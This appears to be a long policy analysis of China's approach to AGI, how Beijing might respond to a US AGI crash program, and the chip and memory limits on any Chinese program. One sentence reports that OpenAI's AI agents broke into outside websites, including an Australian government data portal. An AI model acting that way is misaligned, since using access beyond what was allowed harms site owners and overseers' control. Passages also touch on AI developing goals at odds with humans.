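The list shows that officials in many places fund research under the name of general AI. It is weaker evidence of a national commitment to AGI, because several items use the term loosely. The Inner Mongolia contest that Johnson mentions was about applications, and Shanghai's program divided general AI into fields such as "embodied", "spatial" and "group" intelligence. Zilan Qian of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy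 documents for achievements. They can similarly misjudge China's intentions if they assume that every local plan was ordered by the central government.

Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and technology, make a different case for taking China's interest in AGI seriously. They were responding to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general, who had praised China for applying AI while American companies chased AGI. The CSET researchers agree that China is ahead in applying AI, but they argue that it has never given up on AGI and is trying several routes to it, including large language models, brain-inspired AI, systems that link human brains to computers, and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world.

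Several leading Chinese scientists expect embodied AI to reach an early form of AGI before other approaches do. A robot in a factory keeps encountering new situations, learns from the results and can pass on what it has learned to other robots. If they are right, a humanoid robot sorting parts is both an application of AI and an experiment in AGI, so including such robots in a government plan doesn't show whether the government wants AGI or the wide use of AI.

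This would explain why Xi's January list of future industries included embodied AI but not large models. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the industry ministry said in December that it would encourage research on brain-inspired AI and on "world models", which learn how their surroundings behave. But a government that backs many routes cheaply is hedging in case one of them works, rather than committing the country's resources to a result.

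The Skeptic won ChinaTalk's staged debate, especially on government policy. The newsletter found no clear sign that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. RAND's *Full Stack* likewise treats Chinese AI policy mainly as industrial policy, which runs from chips and data centers to applications and aims at growth and self-reliance. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that officials also have a political motive, because they want AI they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy.

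Beijing may also favor the wide use of AI partly because a shortage of chips leaves it little choice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction Chinese developers have taken to both government priorities and the constraints they face. Plentiful chips could therefore change their goals. On present evidence, the skeptics are right about the state's priorities, and CSET is right that AGI research continues alongside them. Johnson is right that AGI research and the wide use of AI help each other, but he has not shown that they have equal weight.

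### Why a government might prefer diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the best-known reason to put diffusion first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a book on how new technologies let one great power overtake another, he emphasizes general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer, which can raise productivity in almost every industry. He argues that a common explanation, that a country rises by inventing first and dominating a new industry while the profits are high, misses this effect.

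Such technologies take a long time to produce large benefits, because companies must first redesign their factories, buy complementary equipment and train people. The country that spreads the technology most widely therefore gains the most, even if it didn't invent it. Ding emphasizes education and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers, because a few brilliant laboratories cannot modernize an economy by themselves.

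His historical cases compare countries that led in invention with countries that led in use. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power after spreading machine tools and standardized parts through its factories. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because of its success in consumer electronics and memory chips. But the United States spread computing more widely through its economy, and Japan never overtook it.

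A government that accepted this argument would have good reasons to stay out of an AGI race. If the economy needs twenty years to absorb a technology, a six-month lead is worth little. A follower can copy much of what the leader discovers at lower cost and spend the savings on engineers, software and data. China's AI+ plan is close to the policy that follows from Ding's theory, whether or not its drafters had the theory in mind.

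An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika summarized in November 2026, disputes the common belief that China leads in using AI. Chinese companies use cloud computing less, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large as China's. When small Chinese hospitals tried to adopt DeepSeek's model in 2025, some had no system that could collect the necessary data. Many rural clinics still kept patient records on paper.

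The industry ministry claims that over 30 percent of large industrial companies now use AI, but this is weak evidence of wide use because a company can count as a user after one small trial. Ding's argument implies that China should address weaknesses in adoption by spending more on clinics' records and companies' software, since a larger training cluster would not help a hospital without digital files.

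AGI might not follow this pattern, however. A system that matched people at all cognitive work could itself do much of the redesigning and training that slowed the spread of earlier technologies. Schneider makes a modest version of this point when he suggests that a model still needs work if it cannot teach a small-business owner how to use it. If AGI could speed up its own adoption, a short lead might become a lasting one. A decisive military advantage would matter even sooner, whatever happened to productivity. Ding's argument therefore gives leaders a reason to decline a race only if they believe advanced AI will spread like earlier technologies.

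### Signs of a change

In 2025, ChinaTalk named two developments that would make it reconsider its verdict: a radical centralization of resources by the government or major investors, and a change in their public tone. Either could have another explanation, so the two would be most convincing together. If the state centralized resources, it would take chips and researchers from other uses and give them to a few laboratories assigned to build AGI.

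By early December 2026 Beijing had centralized some resources, but for purposes other than AGI. In October it founded National Data Group, a state company that will pool data and share them among industries and regions. Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's science and technology commission, attended the launch and called the company an important strategic decision by the top leadership, according to *Китай создал государственную компанию для развития ИИ*. Better data would help anyone training AI, but the company does not control chips, and its stated task of making data available across the economy suits AI+ better than an AGI program. The state's investment in DeepSeek is more relevant to AGI, though it left Liang in charge and was one stake among several.

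In public, senior leaders have kept to their earlier themes. In November Li Qiang called for "people-centric" AI, open source and human control at an internet conference, according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). Gao Wen advises the government on AI and runs a major state laboratory. ChinaTalk's Believer had cited him as a sign of racing because he wrote in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak to strong AI and called AI the commanding height of great-power competition. At a recent forum in Hong Kong he said that development came first and that China need not slow it for fear of losing control, according to *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. He wanted limits only on systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. He opposed a pause, but his remarks fell well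 short of a call for a crash program.

The tone has changed most clearly on the dangers of AI. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Even so, it describes AI very differently from Yang, who presented it as a production tool five months earlier. Leaders who came to believe in an intelligence explosion would have a new reason for caution and, for the first time, a reason to fear that another country might reach one first.

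## How would Beijing be likely to answer a US crash program?

Beijing could copy a US crash program for AGI, ignore it, let the Americans go first and then follow them, threaten or sabotage the program, or offer Washington a bargain. It could also combine some of these responses.

### Five possible answers

Starting its own crash program for AGI would be Beijing's most demanding response. Chinese leaders would have to believe that AGI was feasible within a few years and that coming second would be disastrous. They would also have to take scarce chips and researchers from companies that use them to make money.

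China might start a matching program late, after an American breakthrough, because that would prove AGI feasible in a way that the announcement of an American program would not. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern imagines the United States reaching AGI a year or two before China. Xi then realizes his mistake, declares an emergency and starts his own program. Gwern wants supporters of a race to explain what the United States would do with its year in the lead. His scenario fits the history of the atomic bomb, which China built knowing that it could be done.

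Fast following means letting a rival lead and then copying its results at lower cost. Chinese AI companies already work this way, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls them "fast followers to the frontier". The strategy requires a steady supply of knowledge from abroad and a delay short enough to do no lasting harm. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* cited two estimates of that delay: a US government center that tests AI models put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the best American models, and the research institute Epoch AI put the average Chinese delay at about seven months.

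A US crash program would make it harder for Chinese companies to follow American ones. If the US government stopped its researchers from publishing and kept the best models inside guarded laboratories, Chinese companies could no longer study the papers or train their own models on the answers of American models. They would depend more on espionage. Following would still be cheaper than leading, but slower and less certain.

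Beijing's least demanding option would be continued diffusion, carrying on with its AI+ plan on the view that AGI is distant or will take decades to change the economy. Beijing could still tighten its control over AI companies without giving them a new goal. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that China relies on state steering, directing private firms through rules, funds, procurement and Party channels without owning them. A state takeover could drive away the researchers who make the companies valuable.

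The Cairo Review article lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harsher measures. Four are a company that resists state guidance, a serious safety or political incident, a war or acute crisis, and a loss of control over computing power. The fifth, "perhaps most important", is evidence that the United States has crossed a dangerous threshold in AI while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's. Even then, according to the article, Beijing would probably begin with stricter licensing, compulsory access to models and control over who gets computing power. Americans could easily mistake these measures for the start of a crash program.

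The best-known case for expecting threats or sabotage is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. The three warn that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. They describe a standoff similar to nuclear deterrence, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each state holds back from seeking dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt, first covertly and in the extreme case by bombing data centers.

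To carry this out, China would have to find the data centers that mattered, damage them without starting a war, and do it again when the Americans rebuilt. It would also have to judge when to act, which is harder than recognizing a nuclear attack because nobody outside a laboratory can easily tell how close its researchers are to superintelligence. Threats would be easier, and Beijing could begin by threatening to restrict rare earth exports. Like *The Manhattan Trap*, *Superintelligence Strategy* gives better reasons to expect a hostile reaction than to expect a Chinese copy of the program.

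A bargain would need trust, which a US crash program would damage. Geopolitechs, whose author takes part in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, describes several obstacles. Inspectors might need to see a country's training data, code and model weights to check that it was keeping an agreement, but Chinese experts fear that such inspections would be used for spying. Many in China also doubt that an agreement would survive a change of government in Washington. Some think the United States tends to negotiate when its lead is small and apply pressure when its lead is large.

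A crash program would also give Beijing more reason to bargain, because a deal might stop the program. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, the American podcast host Nathan Labenz suggests a possible trade of US chips, and perhaps some knowledge of how to make them, for Chinese expertise in solar energy, batteries and robots. He concedes that his more ambitious ideas, such as jointly controlled computing centers, will not happen soon.

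### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top Chinese player, in Wuzhen, China. Two months later China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

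This sequence is the usual evidence that a foreign success can prompt Beijing to act, but AI was already a priority in China's 2016 Five-Year Plan, as Cognitive Revolution points out. China's legislature approved that plan the day after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, far too soon for it to be a reaction to the match. The US government also published a national strategy for AI research in October 2016, so AlphaGo was not the only foreign example available to the drafters of China's 2017 plan.

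AlphaGo probably persuaded senior leaders that AI deserved its own national plan and a more ambitious goal. But Beijing responded with a broad industrial policy rather than a central laboratory to overtake DeepMind.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a better test, because the US government runs it. China introduced an AI agent for scientific research on 23 December 2025, a month after the mission's launch. A scientist describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent divides it into steps, assigns computing time on the national supercomputing network, runs the simulations and writes a report.

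Chinese engineers are unlikely to have built their AI science system in the month after Genesis began, though officials may have hurried the launch once they saw what Washington was doing. *China launches super-powered AI science system*, a *South China Morning Post* article carried by The Star, presents the agent as a challenge to Genesis. But the supercomputing network dates from 2023, had been open to users since April 2024 and linked more than 30 centers. Beijing's AI+ plan had also called for using AI in scientific discovery three months before Genesis.

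The same article calls Genesis "Washington's answer", apparently to AI+, so each country's program appears as a reply to the other's. If a Chinese AGI program began soon after an American one, historians would likewise have trouble telling whether it was a response.

If the Chinese system was a response, it took little new work, because China already had the network and needed only to add the agent. An AGI program would need a great deal of computing power that China does not have, so the speed of this launch is weak evidence of how fast Beijing could match a US AGI program.

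### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it first gave access to selected companies that maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems. By June, according to The Cairo Review, there were reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Mythos was therefore a more direct threat to China than AlphaGo, and closer to what a US crash program might produce.

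Much of Beijing's visible reaction concerned China's own models. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed these curbs on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). Concern about Mythos was one reason. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

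China's draft AI export controls cover models trained on sensitive Chinese data and set technical thresholds for the most advanced systems. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists these as 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on certain rankings. The training threshold is about seven times the largest Chinese training run that Luong listed for 2025. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent attacks on infrastructure and government systems, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026).

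The ministries invited comments until 15 November but made exporters register immediately. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the export list that did this. So far the system has supervised open models more than it has suppressed them. Foreigners can still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and the draft promises easier licensing for open-source technology. On 22 October an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and its competitor MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

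Chinese companies set out to catch up with Mythos. A co-founder of Zhipu predicted a Chinese model of the same class before the end of 2026, and the think tank IAPS estimated February 2027, as ChinaTalk reported. Beijing, at least publicly, left this work to the companies and announced no crash program.

Eight months is a short time, and a secret program might not have come to light. Mythos also came from a company, so Beijing's reaction to it does not directly show how Beijing would react to an American state program. But the difference between a company and a state program may matter less to Beijing than to Washington. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the leading American laboratories as part of a national security project, and that they cite the Anthropic engineers who work inside the NSA. If Chinese leaders agree, an official crash program would surprise them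 less than its American supporters or critics expect.

### The dialogue with Washington

Mythos also seems to have helped restart official talks on AI. The two governments had met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and the Americans left dissatisfied. Geopolitechs reports that they complained the Chinese delegation was mostly diplomats and generalists. On 24 April 2026, soon after Mythos appeared, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May.

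In September, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first session on AI in the United States, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the regular trade talks. On 25 September the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the State Council calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

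The dialogue has produced little since then. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. In its summary, China promised more cooperation on AI, NDTV reported. Trump said both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The next session was due on 27 November, and neither government appears to have published any results by early December.

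The incident channel could matter most if a US crash program made Beijing nervous. In 2026 OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents did the same to Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have to convince Beijing that China was not under attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a researcher who thinks it is unclear how either government could convince the other of this. The channel's value will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers when the other side calls.

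Beijing was willing to hold AI talks in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. It would probably keep talking after a US crash program began, if only to learn more about the program. But a deal in which both countries gave up such programs would go much further than anything now under discussion. Kyle Chan, a Brookings specialist, called a grand bargain "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

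### What visitors heard in China

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is one of the few people who have asked anyone in China how Beijing would react to an American AGI program. After two weeks in the country, he published *Why a US AI “Manhattan Project” could backfire*, which describes considerable technical competence in China but a lack of money and will for a push toward AGI.

Todd also asked what might prompt Beijing to take AGI seriously. Most of the people he spoke to said they did not know. One suggestion was that a high-profile AI project led by the US government would do it fastest, especially if its stated aim was American dominance. He concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project could easily defeat their own purpose. If Washington wanted to keep its lead, it would do better to stay quiet or to combine the project with much stricter export controls.

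This is weak evidence because a visitor is unlikely to meet the few officials who would make the decision, and the people he does meet may hope to talk Americans out of a race. The suggestion is also about which trigger would be fastest, not how likely it is to work, so a US program could be the most likely of several unlikely ways to start a Chinese one.

Labenz also spent two weeks in China in 2026 and heard nobody there talk about AI as a race. He did not name the people he met, so readers cannot judge how much they knew. He became convinced that memories of foreign domination have made the Chinese determined never to fall behind in an important technology again. If both impressions are right, China could be calm about AI today and still react strongly to a US program that openly aimed to keep it in second place.

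### Three scenarios for a Chinese Mythos

In July 2026 four ChinaTalk staff members estimated how Beijing would react when a Chinese company built a model with hacking ability comparable to Claude Mythos's. Their question wasn't about a US program, but the answers are still useful because in either case the same leaders would have to decide how far to trust private companies with a powerful technology.

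ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* tells three stories about an imaginary Zhipu model, GLM 6:

- *Let it rip.* Zhipu publishes the model's weights as usual. Officials learn what it can do only afterwards, and they check later models more strictly before release.
- *A Chinese Glasswing.* Ministries and large state companies get the model first and use it to find holes in their own systems, while the intelligence service looks for holes to exploit abroad. The public gets a weakened version months later.
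- *The black box.* The state keeps the full model for itself. Other companies give up much of their computing power to Zhipu, which begins to develop cyber weapons for the government.

The authors gave these probabilities:

| | Let it rip | Chinese Glasswing | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
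| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Only the black box scenario resembles a crash program, and even there the state wants a hacking weapon rather than AGI. The authors' estimates of its probability average a little under 25 percent. They range from 10 to 45 percent even though the authors work together and follow the same news, so readers shouldn't treat any one figure as precise.

Schneider doubts the state would take over, because he thinks Xi learned from his earlier crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot produce such breakthroughs itself. Zakaria was impressed that Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model with no sign of official scrutiny. Ottinger thinks Beijing wants its developers to have good tools, though she worries that everyone qualified to brief the government also has a stake in the industry.

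History supports Zhang's view. China kept its atomic bomb program secret, and under Mao it built whole industrial cities in remote regions to hide them from the Americans and the Soviets. Zhang argues that a model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Her main doubt is about people, since China has few star researchers, they know one another, and the security services may distrust those who have lived abroad.

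A US crash program would strengthen Zhang's case. She expects Beijing to return to its old methods if it comes to see AI as a source of national power comparable to nuclear weapons, and an American Manhattan Project for AGI would give it a strong reason to see AI that way. Schneider's objection would still hold, because a US program would not make Chinese ministries better at research.

Beijing's later actions fit the two milder stories better. The October rules let companies keep publishing their models but give officials a list of what is leaving the country. According to ChinaTalk, Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, and Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter Interconnected, also expect something like Anthropic's Glasswing, but started by the state.

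### How much difference would a US program make?

A Chinese crash program that followed an American one would not prove that the American one had caused it. China might have started one anyway. The effect of a US program is the probability of a Chinese program with it, minus the probability without it. The figures below are purely illustrative:

| | With a US program | Without one | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
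| Beijing is already inclined to race | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Beijing is not racing but is easily moved | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Beijing is not racing and is hard to move | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A Chinese program is most likely in the top row, but the American decision would have little influence on it there. In the bottom row, Beijing would probably ignore the American example. The argument that a US program would provoke a Chinese one is strong only in the middle row, where Beijing is not yet racing but could easily be prompted to start.

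The top row is close to the view of Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who said that China was already racing toward AGI. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues similarly that China is applying the real lessons of the original Manhattan Project to AI. But those lessons are to develop talent and fund research steadily, which a country can do for decades without starting a crash program.

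Beijing's present priorities make a low figure in the "without" column more plausible. How far a US program would raise that figure is much harder to judge. Todd's conversations and Zhang's reading of history suggest it could raise it a lot, and the secret project to build an EUV lithography machine shows that Beijing will mobilize when foreigners cut off something it needs. But AlphaGo led to an industrial policy, and Mythos to export rules and talks. On this record, announcing a US program would probably have a modest effect by itself. Beijing would be more likely to support its leading companies, watch them more closely and try harder to learn what the Americans were doing.

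A dramatic American success could have a much larger effect on Beijing, as Gwern expects. But a private American company might also reach AGI first without a crash program, and that would alarm Chinese leaders too. Beijing would then be more likely to respond strongly with or without a US crash program, and the difference between the two cases might stay small. Gwern's warning therefore applies to any American success, whether by the government or a private company.

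The calculation also leaves out timing. If a US program led China to start its own in 2028 instead of 2032, the table would show no effect over ten years, even though both countries would have four fewer years to learn how to control AGI. And the calculation covers only the mirror response, in which China starts its own program. A US program could make war more likely by giving Beijing a reason to attack American data centers, even if it barely changed the chance of a Chinese program.

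## What would a Chinese AGI program look like, and what would limit it?

If Beijing launched a crash program for AGI, it could build a secret state laboratory, turn an existing company into a national champion, or steer several competing companies toward the goal. In each case, China would have far fewer advanced chips than the United States and only a small number of people who know how to train the best models.

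### Three ways to organize it

A secret state laboratory would most closely resemble the bomb program. The Party would pick a site, assign chips and researchers to it, and stop the researchers from publishing. According to ChinaTalk, some scientists who worked on Two Bombs, One Satellite could not talk about it publicly for decades. But a new laboratory would have to start from scratch, because China's best model builders work at companies, and most of what they have learned from failed experiments is held there too.

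ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang expects the state to absorb part of a company. In the newsletter's black box scenario, Zhipu keeps selling AI products to the public while a sealed-off division works for the government. Officials vet the division's researchers, take away their passports and occasionally recruit a top researcher from a competitor. Zhipu also takes over computing power from its rivals. Some of it is in rented data centers in Southeast Asia, and Washington's new limits would make that capacity harder to get.

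DeepSeek is another possible champion, since a state fund has already invested in it. But it plans to list on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027, according to Forkast, and a company with public shareholders could not easily drop its paying customers to work on a secret state project.

Under state steering, the companies would stay separate and keep competing. Officials would use chips, cheap loans and government contracts to reward work on AGI. They might also take "golden shares", small stakes that carry special rights over a company's decisions. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk thinks golden shares are more likely than a takeover.

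Beijing already steers companies' use of foreign chips, and it does not need to own the companies to do so. It has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. American rules require Chinese buyers to use Nvidia's H200 only inside China, so the two restrictions together left the companies almost nowhere to use the chip.

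### Steering or seizure?

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little reason to take over AI companies because it has so many other ways to influence them. The government can delay a product through model registration or a cybersecurity review, offer a company state-owned customers, or deny it computing power. The article compares the result to an exoskeleton, in which the state builds data centers, sets standards and organizes consortia around private laboratories, making them "function like a national asset" while they remain formally independent.

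Seizing a laboratory could also destroy the qualities that made it valuable, a problem the Cairo Review calls a "paradox of control". Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but the best laboratories depend on elite engineers, open exchange with other researchers and the freedom to try unusual designs. A laboratory that had to report to ministries might lose staff and work more slowly, and extra computing power might not make up for that. Chinese officials seem to share this worry, since their policy documents emphasize better pay, recruitment and movement between companies and research institutes.

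The article also finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work. A secret program built around one of them would have to create the kind of ties to the security services that some American companies already have. If the state steers companies instead, officials may keep adding requirements until the companies can no longer experiment quickly.

Matthew Johnson sees the companies as already integrated into the state. He writes in China Brief (2025) that the new system mobilizes state institutions, elite laboratories and companies "in concert". But the companies still compete with one another for staff and chips.

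That competition also divides scarce chips among many companies, which is the best argument against steering. If six companies equally split the chips that could complete a training run in 100 days, each would need 600 days for the same run, and its model would be out of date before it was finished. Several American companies have enough computing power to train frontier models at the same time, while China may have to concentrate its chips to train one.

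Competition, however, can turn up capable companies that planners would find hard to identify in advance. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that companies with little computing power can make up some of the difference by using it more efficiently, as DeepSeek did. An official choosing a national champion in 2023 would probably not have picked DeepSeek, then a hedge fund's side project. Beijing could try to preserve competition by pooling chips without merging teams. Rival laboratories could then compete for time on one large state cluster, much as research teams compete in the state's "horse racing" contests.

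Beijing's choice might depend on how confident it felt. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese AI policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017 as leaders' view of China's technology and economy has changed. A sudden American lead would change that view again. Leaders might then give companies more freedom to catch up, or take control because they no longer trusted companies to catch up on their own.

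### The program imagined in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a centralized Chinese program in unusual detail. In its scenario, the fictional Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind its fictional American rival, OpenBrain, in mid-2026, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. China's leader has always preferred factories to software, but hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he begins to nationalize AI research.

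This takes about a year. At first the companies only share ideas while they finish their own projects. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their data centers, so that one site might train a new model while another runs experiments. The best researchers eventually move to a closed zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where they live and work under tight security. The group that DeepCent leads uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. Most of the remaining computing power runs services such as social media recommendations or is scattered across small sites.

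In the fictional scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage because its development zone has cut its connections to outside networks. The stolen model then helps Chinese engineers get their different types of chips to work together. China's program starts as a national champion company, becomes a secret laboratory, and relies on theft to keep up.

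The assumptions about technology in *AI 2027* have held up fairly well. Recent estimates put real Chinese models seven or eight months behind American ones. *AI 2027* put Chinese chips about three years behind, and Epoch AI now puts Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia. *AI 2027* forecast that in the year to mid-2026 Huawei would add computing power equivalent to 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of 2026 is 880,000.

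*AI 2027* probably set China's share of the world's computing power too high. If the United States has 16 times as much as China, as 80,000 Hours estimates, China's share is at most about 6 percent. The difference may be partly because *AI 2027* assumed about a million legally imported chips, and Beijing has since kept many such chips out.

The scenario's political assumptions have been less accurate. It has China nationalizing AI research in mid-2026, but by then The Cairo Review judged that Beijing was further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assumed. In July, Xi was in Shanghai encouraging open source.

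The scenario's events may simply be happening later than predicted. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. If everything after the scenario's publication in April 2025 moved at that speed, China's change of course would come in about March 2027. But the group graded only its 2025 predictions about AI and the AI industry, and the timing of a leader's change of mind need not follow benchmark scores.

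### How many chips would it take?

A simple formula shows how many chips a training run needs:

chips = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × time)

Peak speed is how many operations a chip can perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilization is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. A chip with a peak speed of 8 × 10^14 operations a second, running at 35 percent utilization for 100 days, would complete about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, so a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 207,000 such chips.

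Huawei's current chip for this purpose is the Ascend 950DT, which RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* reports is designed for training and generating answers. The 950PR, which Huawei makes in larger numbers, has slower memory and mainly processes users' prompts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the 950DT's peak speed as 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast but imprecise format. At that speed, the run would need about 165,000 chips.

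Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will make about 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026, so one run would take about half of the year's output. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chips needed | Share of the 950DTs made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published speed, 35% utilization | 165,000 | 52% |
| Speed 22% below the published figure | 212,000 | 66% |
| 20% utilization | 289,000 | 90% |
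| Half the speed, for more precise 16-bit arithmetic | 331,000 | 103% |
| A run five times as large | 827,000 | 258% |

The lower speed in the table is a realistic possibility. Huawei promised in its roadmap that the 950PR would perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, but the first product built on the chip performs 1.56 × 10^15, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026).

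Utilization is also likely to be lower, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. RAND reports that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware by June 2025.

Even so, China could soon match the largest known training run without a crash program. DeepSeek's planned data center in Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 950DT chips, could do it in about 103 days under the assumptions in the table's first row. The chips went into production late in 2026, so this is unlikely before 2027.

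By then a frontier training run may need more computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips about once a year. If that growth continued and Huawei kept to its plan, a frontier run would need about two and a half times as many Huawei chips each year. But the growth may have slowed. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's best guess, though very uncertain, was that no company had done a training run much larger than the largest of early 2025. A program would also need chips for experiments, failed runs and using the finished model.

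The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that feed data to advanced AI processors, also limits Huawei's output. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be at most 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

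Nvidia's chips are also improving faster than Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds, based on the two companies' published plans, that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful in 2027. Money and political pressure can help China expand its memory factories, but would take years to close a gap of this size.

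Beijing could get more computing power quickly by letting in the roughly 600,000 Nvidia H200s stored in Hong Kong. Each performs calculations about as fast as an H100, and together they have about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

### Making the chips work together

The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and each chip may spend more time waiting as the number of chips grows. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). A run on 165,000 chips would need about 20 of these systems.

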